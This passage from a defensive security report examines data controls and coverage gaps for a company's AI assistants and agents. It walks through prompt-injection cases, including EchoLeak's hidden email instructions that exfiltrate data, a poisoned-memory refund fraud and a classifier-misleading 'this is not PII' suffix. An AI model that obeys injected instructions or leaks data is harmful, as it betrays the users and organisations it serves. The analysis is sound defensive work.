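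Those rows may no longer trigger a content rule. If Tarn's rule requires ten staff numbers, the whole file matches but a passage with four rows does not. A rule based on the source file's label avoids this problem. Microsoft offers one for Copilot that keeps the contents of labelled files and emails out of answers, although an answer may still cite the file, and the file's name could reveal sensitive information.

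The application then joins the rows to the manager's question to make the prompt. Labels don't apply directly to prompts or responses, according to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*. A separate DLP rule can check prompts for sensitive content, but Microsoft says it examines only the text the user types. It therefore misses the rows the application adds, as well as the contents of the spreadsheet if an employee uploads it to the chat.

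Copilot Chat shows the most restrictive label among the sources it used. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, points out that the label is only displayed, so text pasted elsewhere doesn't keep it.

Labels last longer when the assistant produces a file. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates inherit the highest label on the data it used. When Kusenberg had it write a Word report on a fictional acquisition, the report was automatically labeled "Highly Confidential". Inheritance handles paraphrase better than any content matching because it depends on the source of the information rather than its wording. Users can still replace an inherited label, and by default they have to give a reason only when they choose a lower one.

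Retrieval is the last step at which the assistant has both the file's label and its access list, so it is the best place to block the spreadsheet. Bertram compares four ways to do that in Microsoft's products.

| Method | Effect on Copilot | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without the EXTRACT right | Can't summarise the file | They can't copy text from it either |
| Double Key Encryption | Can't read the file, because Microsoft holds only one of two keys | The company has to run its own key service |
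| DLP rule based on the label | Can't use the contents in answers | None outside Copilot |
| Label setting that blocks content analysis | Can't use the file in Word, Excel, PowerPoint or Outlook, but Copilot Chat and Teams still have access | They lose text prediction, recommended labels and DLP warnings |

The last method could make Tarn less safe, because it switches off DLP warnings and automatic labelling in those apps while leaving the file available in Copilot Chat. For a pay spreadsheet that HR staff edit every day, the DLP rule is the most practical choice, but it requires a premium licence and doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. The rule originally covered only files in Microsoft's own cloud storage, but the Microsoft 365 Roadmap (2026) listed an extension to all storage locations as launched by July.

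### Oversharing

HR's mistake with the spreadsheet is an example of oversharing, or giving people access to more than they need. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" that her job ends in February. Bargury of Zenity, which sells monitoring for agents, told John that the company had seen many real cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access, but gave no figures. Microsoft, which has less reason to exaggerate the problem, also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

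In these cases, the assistant follows the permissions, but they were already too broad because of old group memberships, public links or sites open to the whole company. The effort of finding the files used to protect them. A curious employee might have needed hours to find the pay spreadsheet, but the purchasing manager in the example found it without looking.

Oversharing also helps outsiders. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that, without DLP policies for Copilot, someone who takes over an employee's account can use the assistant to search everything that employee can open. An attacker who hijacks the assistant through an email can do the same.

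An assistant can also widen access by itself. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions in a shared Teams channel but checks only the access rights of the person who asks. Everyone else in the channel can read the answer, including people who can't open the source file. The person asking gets a warning about this from Microsoft, and administrators can switch the agent off.

Data security posture management (DSPM) can find oversharing because it reports who can reach sensitive data as well as where it is stored. Microsoft's version runs a weekly risk assessment by default, which could flag a confidential spreadsheet that all of Tarn's staff can open. But the product can't determine who should have access, so the file stays open to all staff until someone in HR decides.

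Narrowing access to the spreadsheet is the most complete remedy because it works whether an employee uses the assistant, the search box or a link. Restricted Content Discovery, a SharePoint feature that hides a whole site from Copilot, is quicker, but an employee who already had the link could still open the spreadsheet.

DLP rules based on labels help only if the files are labelled, and the files that people forget to restrict may well be the ones they forget to label. Microsoft plans a rule that would keep unlabelled files already classified as sensitive out of answers from Copilot's Cowork feature. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives an estimated release date of January 2027.

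### Filtering before or after retrieval

Tarn's office assistant comes with permission checks, but a company that builds its own system has to add them. For example, if Tarn's engineers let the customer-service agent search past support chats, they need a check to ensure that each customer gets answers based only on their own chats.

A company can store a customer number with every passage and search only the passages that belong to the customer who is asking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this metadata filtering and rates it adequate if the company also protects the metadata from errors and tampering. But when access rules change, the search applies the old rules until engineers update every affected passage.

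A stronger option is to keep the most sensitive material in a separate index that ordinary searches can't reach. This works better for a few restricted categories than for thousands of customers, because each combination of access rights needs its own index.

The engineers could instead search everything, then remove what the customer may not see before the model reads the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this the easiest design to build and the weakest, and rates it "insufficient alone". If the filter fails, other customers' chats go into the prompt. Filtering after the search can also make answers worse. If the search returns the ten closest passages and eight belong to other customers, the model gets only two, even if more of this customer's chats rank further down.

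Filtering the finished answer is even weaker, because the model has already combined the passages and a sentence in the answer has no access list to check. An output filter might recognise an address as personal information, but it would need to know whose it was to decide whether this customer should see it. Paraphrasing makes that harder, as it does for DLP.

The later checks are still useful as a backup. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of systems that retrieve documents for a model, argues that checking a user's identity before the search is no longer enough. It describes a second permission check on the retrieved text, which also removes sensitive details the user has no right to see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines all three designs in its main example, reserving the separate index for restricted material.

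These controls depend on accurate records of who may see what. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting these systems, cites a defence that remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' metadata labels were wrong. It also cites a confidentiality filter whose recall (the share of relevant cases it catches) fell to about 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

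Using a model to make the access decision doesn't remove the problem. *ARBITER* (2025) added AI-driven filtering to ordinary role-based permissions and reached 85% accuracy on an artificial set of roles and documents. A 15% error rate would be unacceptable in an access list, and *ARBITER* says the system isn't ready for deployment. Ordinary code should make the comparison whenever Tarn has a customer number to check.

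Even retrieval that enforces every permission correctly can't stop an authorised user from leaking what they find. The purchasing manager had permission to open the spreadsheet, so every design described here would have let the assistant use it.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Early in 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential even though customers had set DLP policies to prevent it. Customers first reported this on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February. TechInformed reports that a fix was rolling out by 10 February and had reached most affected environments by 20 February.

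The fault affected emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up these messages despite their labels. Public copies of the incident notice don't give the number of organisations affected or the date the fault began. The notice also appeared on a support site for National Health Service (NHS) staff in England, but the NHS said the fault had exposed no patient information, according to TahawulTech.

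Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That is consistent with the folders involved, since people can normally read their own sent mail. Microsoft's claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept, because the policies were meant to keep these emails out of Copilot and failed to do so for at least two weeks.

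The direct harm was probably small, but the policy was also a safeguard against other failures. If a stranger's email had hijacked the assistant during those weeks, the assistant could have searched the user's confidential sent mail, which the DLP rule should have prevented.

Most other controls had little chance of detecting the problem. The identity checks passed because each user was entitled to read the emails. A DSPM review of the settings would have found the policy correctly configured. Encryption probably wouldn't have helped, because the person who encrypts a message always keeps the EXTRACT right, so Copilot can return the message to them.

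The application layer had the best chance of detecting the failure, through Copilot's audit log. Microsoft says the log records each item Copilot accessed, the item's label and the details of any policy that restricted access. If the log was complete, a security team could have searched it for confidential emails that Copilot had read without a policy stopping it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes an earlier flaw, reportedly fixed in August 2025, that let users summarise files through Copilot without creating a log entry.

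A simple test could also have found the fault. Office365ITPros sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot found the message but withheld its contents, because the fix had already arrived. A company that ran the same test every week, with a message in each mail folder, wouldn't have had to wait for Microsoft's advisory.

### Training data and agent memory

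Data that shapes a model's later behaviour needs protection from tampering as well as theft. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, covers both. It advises organisations to track where data came from, use hashes and digital signatures to detect unauthorised changes, and delete data securely when they no longer need it. It also recommends classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. Copilot now does something close to this for the files it generates.

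Tarn's engineers could record the source of each support chat they save for training, and hash the file when they save it and again before training. Comparing the hashes would show whether the file had changed, but not whether its contents were true or harmless, so a customer's false claim in the original chat would pass the check. But the source records would let the engineers find and remove every chat from that customer.

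They should do this before training, because deleting a chat afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The reliable fix is usually to retrain the model without the chat, which is expensive.

An agent's memory is easier to correct because it consists of separate notes, which Tarn can delete individually if it has recorded their sources. As with training files, a hash would show whether a note was changed later, but not whether it was false from the start.

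Deletion also has to cover the copies an assistant creates. Microsoft keeps Copilot prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, and if several retention policies apply, it uses the longest retention period. If Tarn's HR department found its mistake and restricted or deleted the pay spreadsheet, the purchasing manager's chat history could still contain the answer about Dana's salary.

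## How is coverage mapped, and where do the gaps appear?

A security team can look for gaps by listing the steps of an attack and checking each control against each step. The result is a coverage matrix, with attack steps as rows and deployed controls as columns.

### Building and testing a matrix

Each cell gets one of four marks. "Prevents" means the control can stop the step, "detects" means it can alert someone in time to respond, and "limits" means it reduces the damage if the step succeeds. "No view" means the control gets no information about the step. A fifth mark, "allows", is useful for a control that handles the step and finds nothing wrong with it, as a sign-in service does when a tricked assistant opens a file that its user is allowed to open. A row with no "prevents", "detects" or "limits" is a gap.

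The columns should describe controls as the company has configured them. "DLP" is too vague, because a DLP product may have dozens of rules with only some switched on. "DLP rule that keeps files labelled Confidential out of the assistant's answers" is specific enough to check. Rows should be equally specific. "Data leaves" may have to be split into two rows if data can leave both through a browser and by email, since different controls apply.

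The first marks are only guesses, so the team then tests the cells. To test the injection filter on the office assistant, a Tarn engineer could use an outside account to send an email asking the assistant to add a nonsense word to its next summary. If the word turns up, the filter missed the instruction. Each result needs a date, because the vendor can change the model or the filter at any time.

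A couple of attempts are enough to test a firewall rule, but not a filter. If a filter caught all ten test emails, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)), and that assumes the ten emails resemble real attacks. A filter's cell in the coverage map should therefore hold a measured rate instead of a tick. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), a research centre at the US non-profit MITRE, has a similar concern about maps of ordinary attacks. A summary in its *Blog Posts* describes a way to measure how deep and effective detection is, which a coloured map of covered techniques doesn't show.

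### Where the rows and columns come from

The Cyber Defense Matrix, created by Sounil Yu, helps with the columns of a coverage map. OWASP's *Cyber Defense Matrix* describes it as a response to a market in which buyers struggle to work out what products do. It is a five-by-five grid of assets (devices, applications, networks, data and users) and functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). The assets closely match the five layers, with users in place of identity.

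In a talk recorded in KuppingerCole's *Cyber Defense Matrix*, Yu shows the audience a jumble of security buzzwords and asks them to spot the gaps. This is hard because people notice only what is in front of them. The gaps are easier to find once Yu sorts the same terms into the grid.

The grid sorts products by purpose, so EDR fills the cell for detecting problems on devices even if the AI assistant runs in a vendor's cloud. The grid can show that Tarn has no way to detect problems in its data, but not whether Tarn would detect a particular attack. The to-do list on the archived project page includes measuring how well a capability works.

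Attack steps can come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques used against AI systems, with case studies and mitigations. It follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. A project with 16 companies helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 20 case studies and 10 mitigations, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates mature threats from emerging ones. The filter could help a small team decide which rows to fill in first.

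Sources disagree about how well ATLAS covers agents. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) found gaps in its coverage of how agents coordinate, and criticised it for relying on documented attacks. But *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) counts attacks on trust between agents among ATLAS's strongest areas. ATLAS was adding agent techniques around that time, which may explain part of the difference, and Cisco was also presenting its own framework. A catalogue of known attacks can't supply every row of a coverage map. For conventional steps such as using a stolen token, ATT&CK is a better source. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's October version added techniques that involve AI.

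An ATLAS mitigation needs more work before it can become a column. CTID's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) defines mitigations as security concepts and classes of technology that can prevent a technique from succeeding, which leaves out controls that only detect an attack or limit its damage. Mitigations also don't specify a technology, so *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that someone has to define what evidence would show that a mitigation is in place. Its method assigns each mitigation mandatory and compensating controls, and links each control to a record an auditor can inspect. For a mitigation that restricts an agent's access, Tarn's control would be the customer-service agent's role in the cloud account, and the evidence would be the role's current permissions.

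Columns can also come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and from the overlays NIST is developing, which adapt the catalogue to AI. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the overlay project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The five planned overlays cover assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers.

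None of NIST's overlays is ready to use. NIST originally aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. A year later, the project's page listed only a concept paper and one annotated outline. The outline, which NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop, covers the general method and predictive AI, so it offers little to a company that uses assistants and agents. Until the overlays appear, MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* is a partial substitute. It gives guidance on securing AI systems and, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, maps ATLAS threats to SP 800-53 controls.

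### EchoLeak and the hosted assistant

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025, built a working attack and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June, according to Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*. In the attack, an outsider sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot reads the email, retrieves sensitive internal data and includes it in the reply. The employee's own software then sends the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

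Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers through the EchoLeak flaw. It still rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) attributes such attacks to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacked any one of these would not be open to this attack, so a useful matrix has a row for each.

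Three of Microsoft's safeguards failed. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions missed the email, and a filter meant to remove outside links from replies left one in. A content security policy, which restricts where a web page can load material from, didn't stop the data from leaving.

The matrix below shows the same attack on Tarn's office assistant, assuming that the assistant has Copilot's original flaw and that Tarn has a DLP rule for labelled files. Tarn's web gateway doesn't decrypt office-suite traffic. "Failed" means that a control was meant to prevent the step but didn't.

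| Attack step | Employee's permissions (identity) | EDR on the laptop (endpoint) | Web gateway (network) | Vendor's filters (application) | DLP rule for labelled files (data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile email reaches the mailbox | No view | No view | No view | Prevents: failed | No view |
| Assistant reads the email | Allows | No view | No view | Prevents: failed | Allows |
| Assistant retrieves internal data | Limits | No view | No view | No view | Limits |
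| Reply with the data reaches the laptop | No view | Allows | Allows | Prevents: failed | No view |
| Data leaves the laptop | No view | Allows | Allows | Prevents: failed | No view |

For the failure in the top row, Reddy and Gujral assume that an ordinary mail filter would deliver the email because it contains only text and no malicious attachment.

Before the attack, Tarn could have looked at this matrix and found no gaps, since every row has at least one control that prevents the step or limits the damage. Removing the failed controls leaves gaps in four of the five rows. Only the retrieval row is still covered, and its two controls limit the loss without preventing it. The employee's permissions keep the assistant out of other people's private files, and the DLP rule keeps labelled files out of its answers, but an unlabelled supplier contract would still leak.

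All four failures are in the column for controls that the vendor runs. Tarn couldn't have adjusted those filters, though it wouldn't have needed to do anything to get the fix. EDR and the web gateway, which Tarn does run, cover none of the rows. A gateway that decrypted the traffic might have blocked the final step, but Microsoft advises against decrypting it.

The EchoLeak case also leaves some cells of the coverage map untested. The published accounts don't show whether a DLP rule would have held back labelled files. This is worth checking, because a Copilot fault in early 2026 caused such rules to fail for some emails.

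Reddy and Gujral also include a matrix, which sets eight possible defences against six parts of the attack. Its columns are useful for mapping coverage, but its marks are predictions. They call the matrix theoretical in its caption and state in their limitations section that they ran no experiments, although they refer at one point to "our tests".

One of their marks is also easy to misread. They mark one rule, which keeps outside email out of answers by default, as failing against the final leak. But they also write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the assistant never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. Both can be true, because the rule can't block an outgoing request, but if it works, the attack never reaches that step. A cell should therefore describe a control's effect on one step, and the team should judge the whole attack from all the rows.

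Their mapping to SP 800-53 is more immediately useful. It matches the hidden instructions to input validation, spam protection and monitoring; the retrieval to least privilege; and the leak to controls on information flow and network boundaries. Copilot's reply also gave no sign that an outside email had influenced it. Tarn's matrix has no row for this, but the SP 800-53 mapping matches it to audit records and their review.

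### What changes for the other two systems

Tarn has more control over where the coding agent and the customer-service agent run, so the useful columns are different.

| Attack step | Coding agent | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads hostile text | Hooks can prevent this if the agent supports them. EDR often has no view. | Tarn's own input filter prevents some attacks. |
| Agent retrieves internal data | A sandbox limits which files it can read. EDR detects some unusual access. | A delegated token limits it to one customer's records. |
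| Data leaves | An outbound allow list prevents this, except through permitted sites. | An outbound allow list prevents this, except through the chat itself. |
| Agent takes a harmful action | A sandbox limits the damage on the laptop. | A refund rule prevents payment to the wrong card but allows a refund based on a false claim. |

For the coding agent, the EDR column changes most, from no coverage to some. Identity coverage may get worse, because a developer's keys can reach the code repository and the cloud account, while an office worker's permissions might cover only email and documents.

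Tarn has the most choice with the customer-service agent, since Tarn's engineers can put a check between the model and any tool. The agent also needs the extra row for harmful actions because it can pay out money without any data leaving, whereas EchoLeak only stole data.

A CSPM column for this agent would show "no view" in every row, but CSPM is still useful for checking that the other columns are accurate. If an engineer switched off the outbound rule last week, the matrix would still show "prevents" in a cell that no longer has a working control.

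Some rows cover harm that an agent can cause without an outside attacker, such as a coding agent deleting a live database.

### Why gaps appear

Two gaps can look the same in a matrix and need different remedies.

Sometimes no control can observe a step in an attack. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's cloud, so the last row of a version of Tarn's matrix for that attack would show "no view" for both EDR and the gateway. Buying a better product for the laptop wouldn't help. The company has to either persuade the vendor to add a control or remove the step itself by disconnecting the mailbox or the agent's web access.

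Other gaps appear where a control handles an event but lacks the information to interpret it. A confused deputy creates this kind of gap because its requests are valid. In the EchoLeak matrix, the permission check correctly establishes that the employee may read the email, and EDR correctly records a browser making a connection. More records of the same kind wouldn't help much, because the missing piece is context, such as the fact that the assistant read a stranger's email just before it started searching for contracts.

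The information needed to explain an incident may be available only to the vendor. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses EchoLeak as a case study and finds two possible explanations: Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Choosing between them would take more data from Microsoft, including the documentation and change logs for its injection defences. The answer matters because better recognition would fix only the first problem.

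A control can also identify a problem without being able to stop it. An audit log might record that the assistant read a confidential file it should have skipped, but by then the answer is on someone's screen. CSPM findings have the same weakness, as do DLP rules that only record violations. The company can add an enforcement point, such as a check that the tool call must pass before it runs, or arrange a faster response. Yu's matrix is relevant to the second option because the bottom of the grid indicates that identifying and protecting depend mostly on technology, while detecting, responding and recovering depend increasingly on people. A "detects" mark is therefore doubtful if nobody is on duty to receive the alert.

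The last cause is harder to find because the cell is already filled in. Tarn's DLP rule works only on labelled files. The IT team might assume that HR labels its pay spreadsheets, while HR assumes that IT has set them to be labelled automatically. Both would agree that the rule is switched on, so the matrix would contain "limits" even though the spreadsheets would still be available to the assistant. Something similar can happen with a vendor if Tarn assumes the vendor tests its filters against new attacks, while the vendor expects customers to restrict what the assistant can read.

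The foreword to Yu's book *Cyber Defense Matrix* suggests using the grid to record who owns each function or asset and who is responsible for handoffs. A team could apply this to a coverage matrix by naming, in every cell marked as covered, the person who maintains the control and the person who acts on its alerts. If the team can't name both, it has probably found a gap.

### Gaps in the research

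*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) applies a similar method to published research. It sorts 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 into the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM), a grid of seven layers by four time scales. These layers are parts of an agent system and its surroundings, so they differ from the five layers of security controls.

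The time scales describe the delay between planting an attack and the harm it causes. An attack may take effect within a single call to the model, later in the same session, or in a future session. The fourth time scale covers harm that isn't tied to sessions, such as a trigger hidden in the model during training or a gradual drift in behaviour.

The table gives the number of papers in each cell. The total of 144 counts some papers more than once because they fall in several cells. "None" marks the seven cells for which Chu found no published defence.

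| Layer | Single call | Same session | Later session | Hidden trigger or drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation: the model itself | 13 | 9, none | 4, none | 6, none |
| Cognitive: planning and reasoning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tool execution | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3, none |
| Coordination between agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1, none |
| Ecosystem: tool servers, packages, model files | 8 | 3 | 1, none | 0, none |
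| Governance: logs and accountability | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Research is concentrated on the left of the grid. Only 9 of the 144 entries concern the bottom three layers and the two slowest time scales. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests either of those time scales, so nobody can use them to tell whether defences against slow attacks are improving.

In one of Chu's invented examples, a customer sends a support agent a receipt with hidden text telling it to remember that this customer's refunds need no checks. The agent saves the note and handles the ticket normally. Six weeks later it finds the note and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Neither session's log contains the whole attack, so a control that reviews one session at a time could miss the connection. Tarn's matrix for the customer-service agent should therefore have separate rows for saving a false note and for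 using it later.

The seven empty cells are weaker evidence than they look, because Chu alone assigned the papers to cells and no second coder checked the decisions. Chu doesn't claim that any cell's count is accurate to better than plus or minus one. The share for the neglected corner stayed below 9% when the coding was randomly changed, but this test can't detect a consistent bias in how Chu read the papers.

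The survey also covers only published defences. It includes just 18 papers on them, and its search excludes most vendor documents and practitioners' conference talks, so a product could already protect a cell that the grid shows as empty. A filled cell could also be poorly protected, because the grid records the coverage claimed for each defence, not how well the defence works.

The survey is also inconsistent about the empty cells. Chu states that three of the seven contain documented attacks, yet six of the seven contain papers, and Chu describes hidden-trigger attacks on models in a cell outside those three. Elsewhere, the survey lists only four cells as having no defence. It is probably right that slow attacks generally get little attention, but the count of seven is too unreliable for a company to base its spending on.

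### Can a control detect an attack at another layer?

Chu also presents a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. If the theorem applied to most real attacks, every layer without its own control would be a gap.

The theorem concerns a control that reads information from only one layer. Call that information *X*. The attack is confined to a different layer, which Chu's appendix defines as leaving the information at every other layer statistically unchanged. The control's alerts depend only on *X*, and *X* has the same distribution with or without the attack, so:

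P(alert during an attack) = P(alert without an attack)

In other words, the control raises an alert during an attack no more often than it raises a false alarm.

The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. If an attack changes nothing that a control can observe, the control can't detect it. The version in the main text assumes only that the attacker places the malicious content in one layer. Its proof also requires that nothing changes in the other layers, which doesn't follow from that assumption. EchoLeak's malicious content was in an email, but the attack also caused a search of internal data, an altered reply and an outgoing connection.

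A more general version allows for small changes. Let *f* be the control's false-positive rate and *c* the share of attacks it catches. Let *δ* be the largest difference that the attack makes to the probability of any event the control could observe. Then:

*c* ≤ *f* + *δ*

If *δ* is zero, the attack is invisible to the control and the theorem applies. If *δ* is 0.2 and the control has a false-positive rate of 1%, it can catch at most 21% of attacks, however well its designers tune it. Decryption can increase *δ* for a web gateway by exposing the contents of requests. An outgoing request with stolen data may have an ordinary size and destination, which makes *δ* small without decryption, but its contents may be very unusual.

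Chu acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover attacks that span layers, controls that read from several layers, or effects that an agent carries from one layer to another. These exceptions include many important real-world cases. Chu writes that dangerous attacks often cross layers and gives three examples. EchoLeak also crossed layers. The survey argues that most deployed controls read from only one layer, but some newer endpoint products combine an agent's prompts and tool calls with the system events that follow.

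The theorem applies best to a hidden trigger in a model. Until the trigger fires, the model behaves normally, so no check on its tool calls or network traffic can find the trigger, but the trigger also does no harm. Once it makes the agent read a file or send data, other controls can observe that action, although they may be unable to distinguish it from legitimate work.

Chu concludes that every layer needs defences, because a rational attacker will choose one that has none. That is reasonable for someone designing a whole agent system, but a company with a limited budget can use its matrix to be more selective, since an attacker who gets in through an undefended layer still has to complete the remaining steps. An attacker could target Tarn's customer-service agent through a chat message, a false memory or a malicious tool server, but sending the order database to an outside server requires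 an outgoing connection in each case. A working outbound rule can block that connection without detecting how the attack began, so Tarn should test that rule before it tries to fill all the empty cells in its matrix.

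## Which controls duplicate one another?

A coverage matrix shows overlaps as well as gaps. When several controls cover the same step, some make up for each other's weaknesses and others only repeat a check. Overlap is especially common in detecting sensitive text in prompts, because browser, endpoint, network and AI companies all sell tools for it.

### One identity number, five inspectors

Suppose Tarn's engineers set up an internal chat page that staff open in a browser. The page's server sends each prompt through an AI gateway to a rented model. A customer in Spain complains about a late delivery and includes their national identity number, which has eight digits and a letter. An employee pastes the complaint into the chat page and asks for a polite reply. Five controls could find the number before the model answers.

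| Inspector | What it can read | Can it identify the employee? | What it can tell about the task | Can it block the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Text typed or pasted into the page, and the reply | Yes | The page and the visible conversation | Yes, before it leaves the browser |
| Endpoint agent | Pasted text and uploaded files, but often not typing | Yes | Which program the text came from | Yes, by stopping the paste or upload |
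| Web gateway | The prompt and reply, if it decrypts the traffic | Yes | The conversation, if it links the messages | Yes, before it reaches the page's server |
| AI gateway | Everything the server sends to the model, including retrieved documents | Only if the server passes on a name | Which application sent the prompt | Yes, before it reaches the provider |
| Provider's own filter | Everything the model receives | No, only Tarn's account | Only what the prompt reveals | Yes, but the provider already has the number |

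Individual products often do less than this. Microsoft's browser check, which is built into Edge for Business, covers typed text only in a list of public AI apps, which wouldn't include Tarn's own page. Web gateways have trouble because chatbots send prompts through undocumented interfaces, so the vendor has to work out each chatbot's format. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) lists four chatbots that the company's web gateway could handle at launch. Cloudflare's separate AI gateway doesn't decode images or attachments, according to its *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, so a photo of the customer's identity card would get through.

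All five inspectors overlap only when the number goes through Tarn's chat page. On other routes, some of them never receive it.

| Route | Browser extension | Endpoint agent | Web gateway | AI gateway | Provider's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn's chat page in the work browser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public chatbot in the work browser | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A chatbot's desktop app | No | Sometimes | If the app accepts decryption | No | Yes |
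| Chatbot on a personal phone | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Customer writing to the customer-service agent | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Vivian_Ma (2025) makes a similar case for Microsoft's products in *Building layered protection*. The browser check covers typed text, endpoint DLP covers pasting and uploads, and network inspection covers desktop apps and browsers such as Opera and Brave. Microsoft profits if customers use all three, but they do cover different activity. If Tarn's staff use a chatbot's desktop app, the web gateway may be the only company control that can inspect their prompts, even though it looks redundant when they use the chatbot's web page.

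### A test for duplication

A second control adds useful redundancy if it uses different evidence, acts at a different moment or keeps working when the first is down; otherwise it only duplicates the first.

Overlapping controls are usually most valuable when they use different evidence. On 3 December 2026, F5, which sells products that inspect application traffic, agreed to buy the agent security company Zenity for about $700 million. According to *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026), Zenity's product learns what each agent can reach and what it is supposed to do. F5 can block traffic but lacks that context, while Zenity can block actions only where another company's platform allows it. If a calendar invite contains a hidden instruction, F5's product might detect it in the traffic, and Zenity's might detect that the agent's next action doesn't fit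 its job. F5 is justifying its own purchase, but the two products do use different evidence.

Two products with different names can also use the same detector. Cloudflare's web gateway uses Prompt Guard 2 to find injected instructions. This Meta classifier missed more than 90% of attacks in eBay's test. If Tarn's AI gateway used it too, an injection that got past one gateway would probably get past the other. Buyers should ask vendors which models their filters run.

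Controls can also share rules. Cloudflare's web gateway and AI gateway use the same detection profiles, so a change to a profile affects both. If a Tarn administrator wrote a pattern for Spanish identity numbers that left out the final letter, both products could miss the number. The AI gateway would still provide some backup, because it doesn't depend on decrypting web traffic. With a correct pattern, it could find the number even if someone exempted the chat page from decryption.

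Acting later than another control helps only if something has changed since the first check or there is still harm to prevent. The browser extension and the web gateway check the same pasted text a fraction of a second apart, so the difference in timing adds nothing. The AI gateway checks the prompt after the server has added any retrieved documents, and can also check the reply. The documents or the reply might contain a different customer's identity number.

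Tarn can test whether one control backs up another by switching the other off. An engineer could paste an invented identity number into the chat page and confirm that the browser extension blocks it, then disable the extension and try again. The second attempt shows whether the web gateway also blocks the number. The engineer should repeat the test on each route, since a backup for the chat page may not cover a desktop app.

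A single product can also contain useful redundancy. Cloudflare's web gateway uses Llama 3 70B, a general language model, to classify prompts, but a prompt that ends with "this is not PII" (personally identifiable information) can mislead it. The gateway also runs Presidio, a specialised detector of personal data that doesn't take instructions from the text. If a model is overloaded or doesn't follow its instructions, the gateway can look up similar earlier prompts and use their categories instead.

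### Forrester's map of the technologies

Forrester's 2026 mapping of AEGIS controls to 23 technology domains can also help buyers find overlaps before they buy. For each domain, it describes what the technology does, where it runs and which existing products have similar capabilities.

Forrester uses AI runtime security as its example of overlap and finds that it shares capabilities with AI detection and response, DLP for AI, and AI-SPM. AI runtime security monitors running AI applications and agents for injections, data theft and unusual actions, and can block or limit them. It may run in an AI gateway, in the application or as a plug-in to an agent framework.

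These products share capabilities but aren't interchangeable. DLP for AI could find the Spanish identity number as well as a runtime product could, but it might miss a dangerous tool call that contains no sensitive data. AI-SPM could report that an agent has no filter, but that wouldn't stop a prompt. AI detection and response is harder to tell apart from AI runtime security, because Forrester's description of runtime security includes detection and response. A buyer comparing those two needs to know what each product inspects and where it can block.

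Forrester advises buyers to start from the missing control, work out which functions they need and where these have to run, then check existing products, and finally list vendors.

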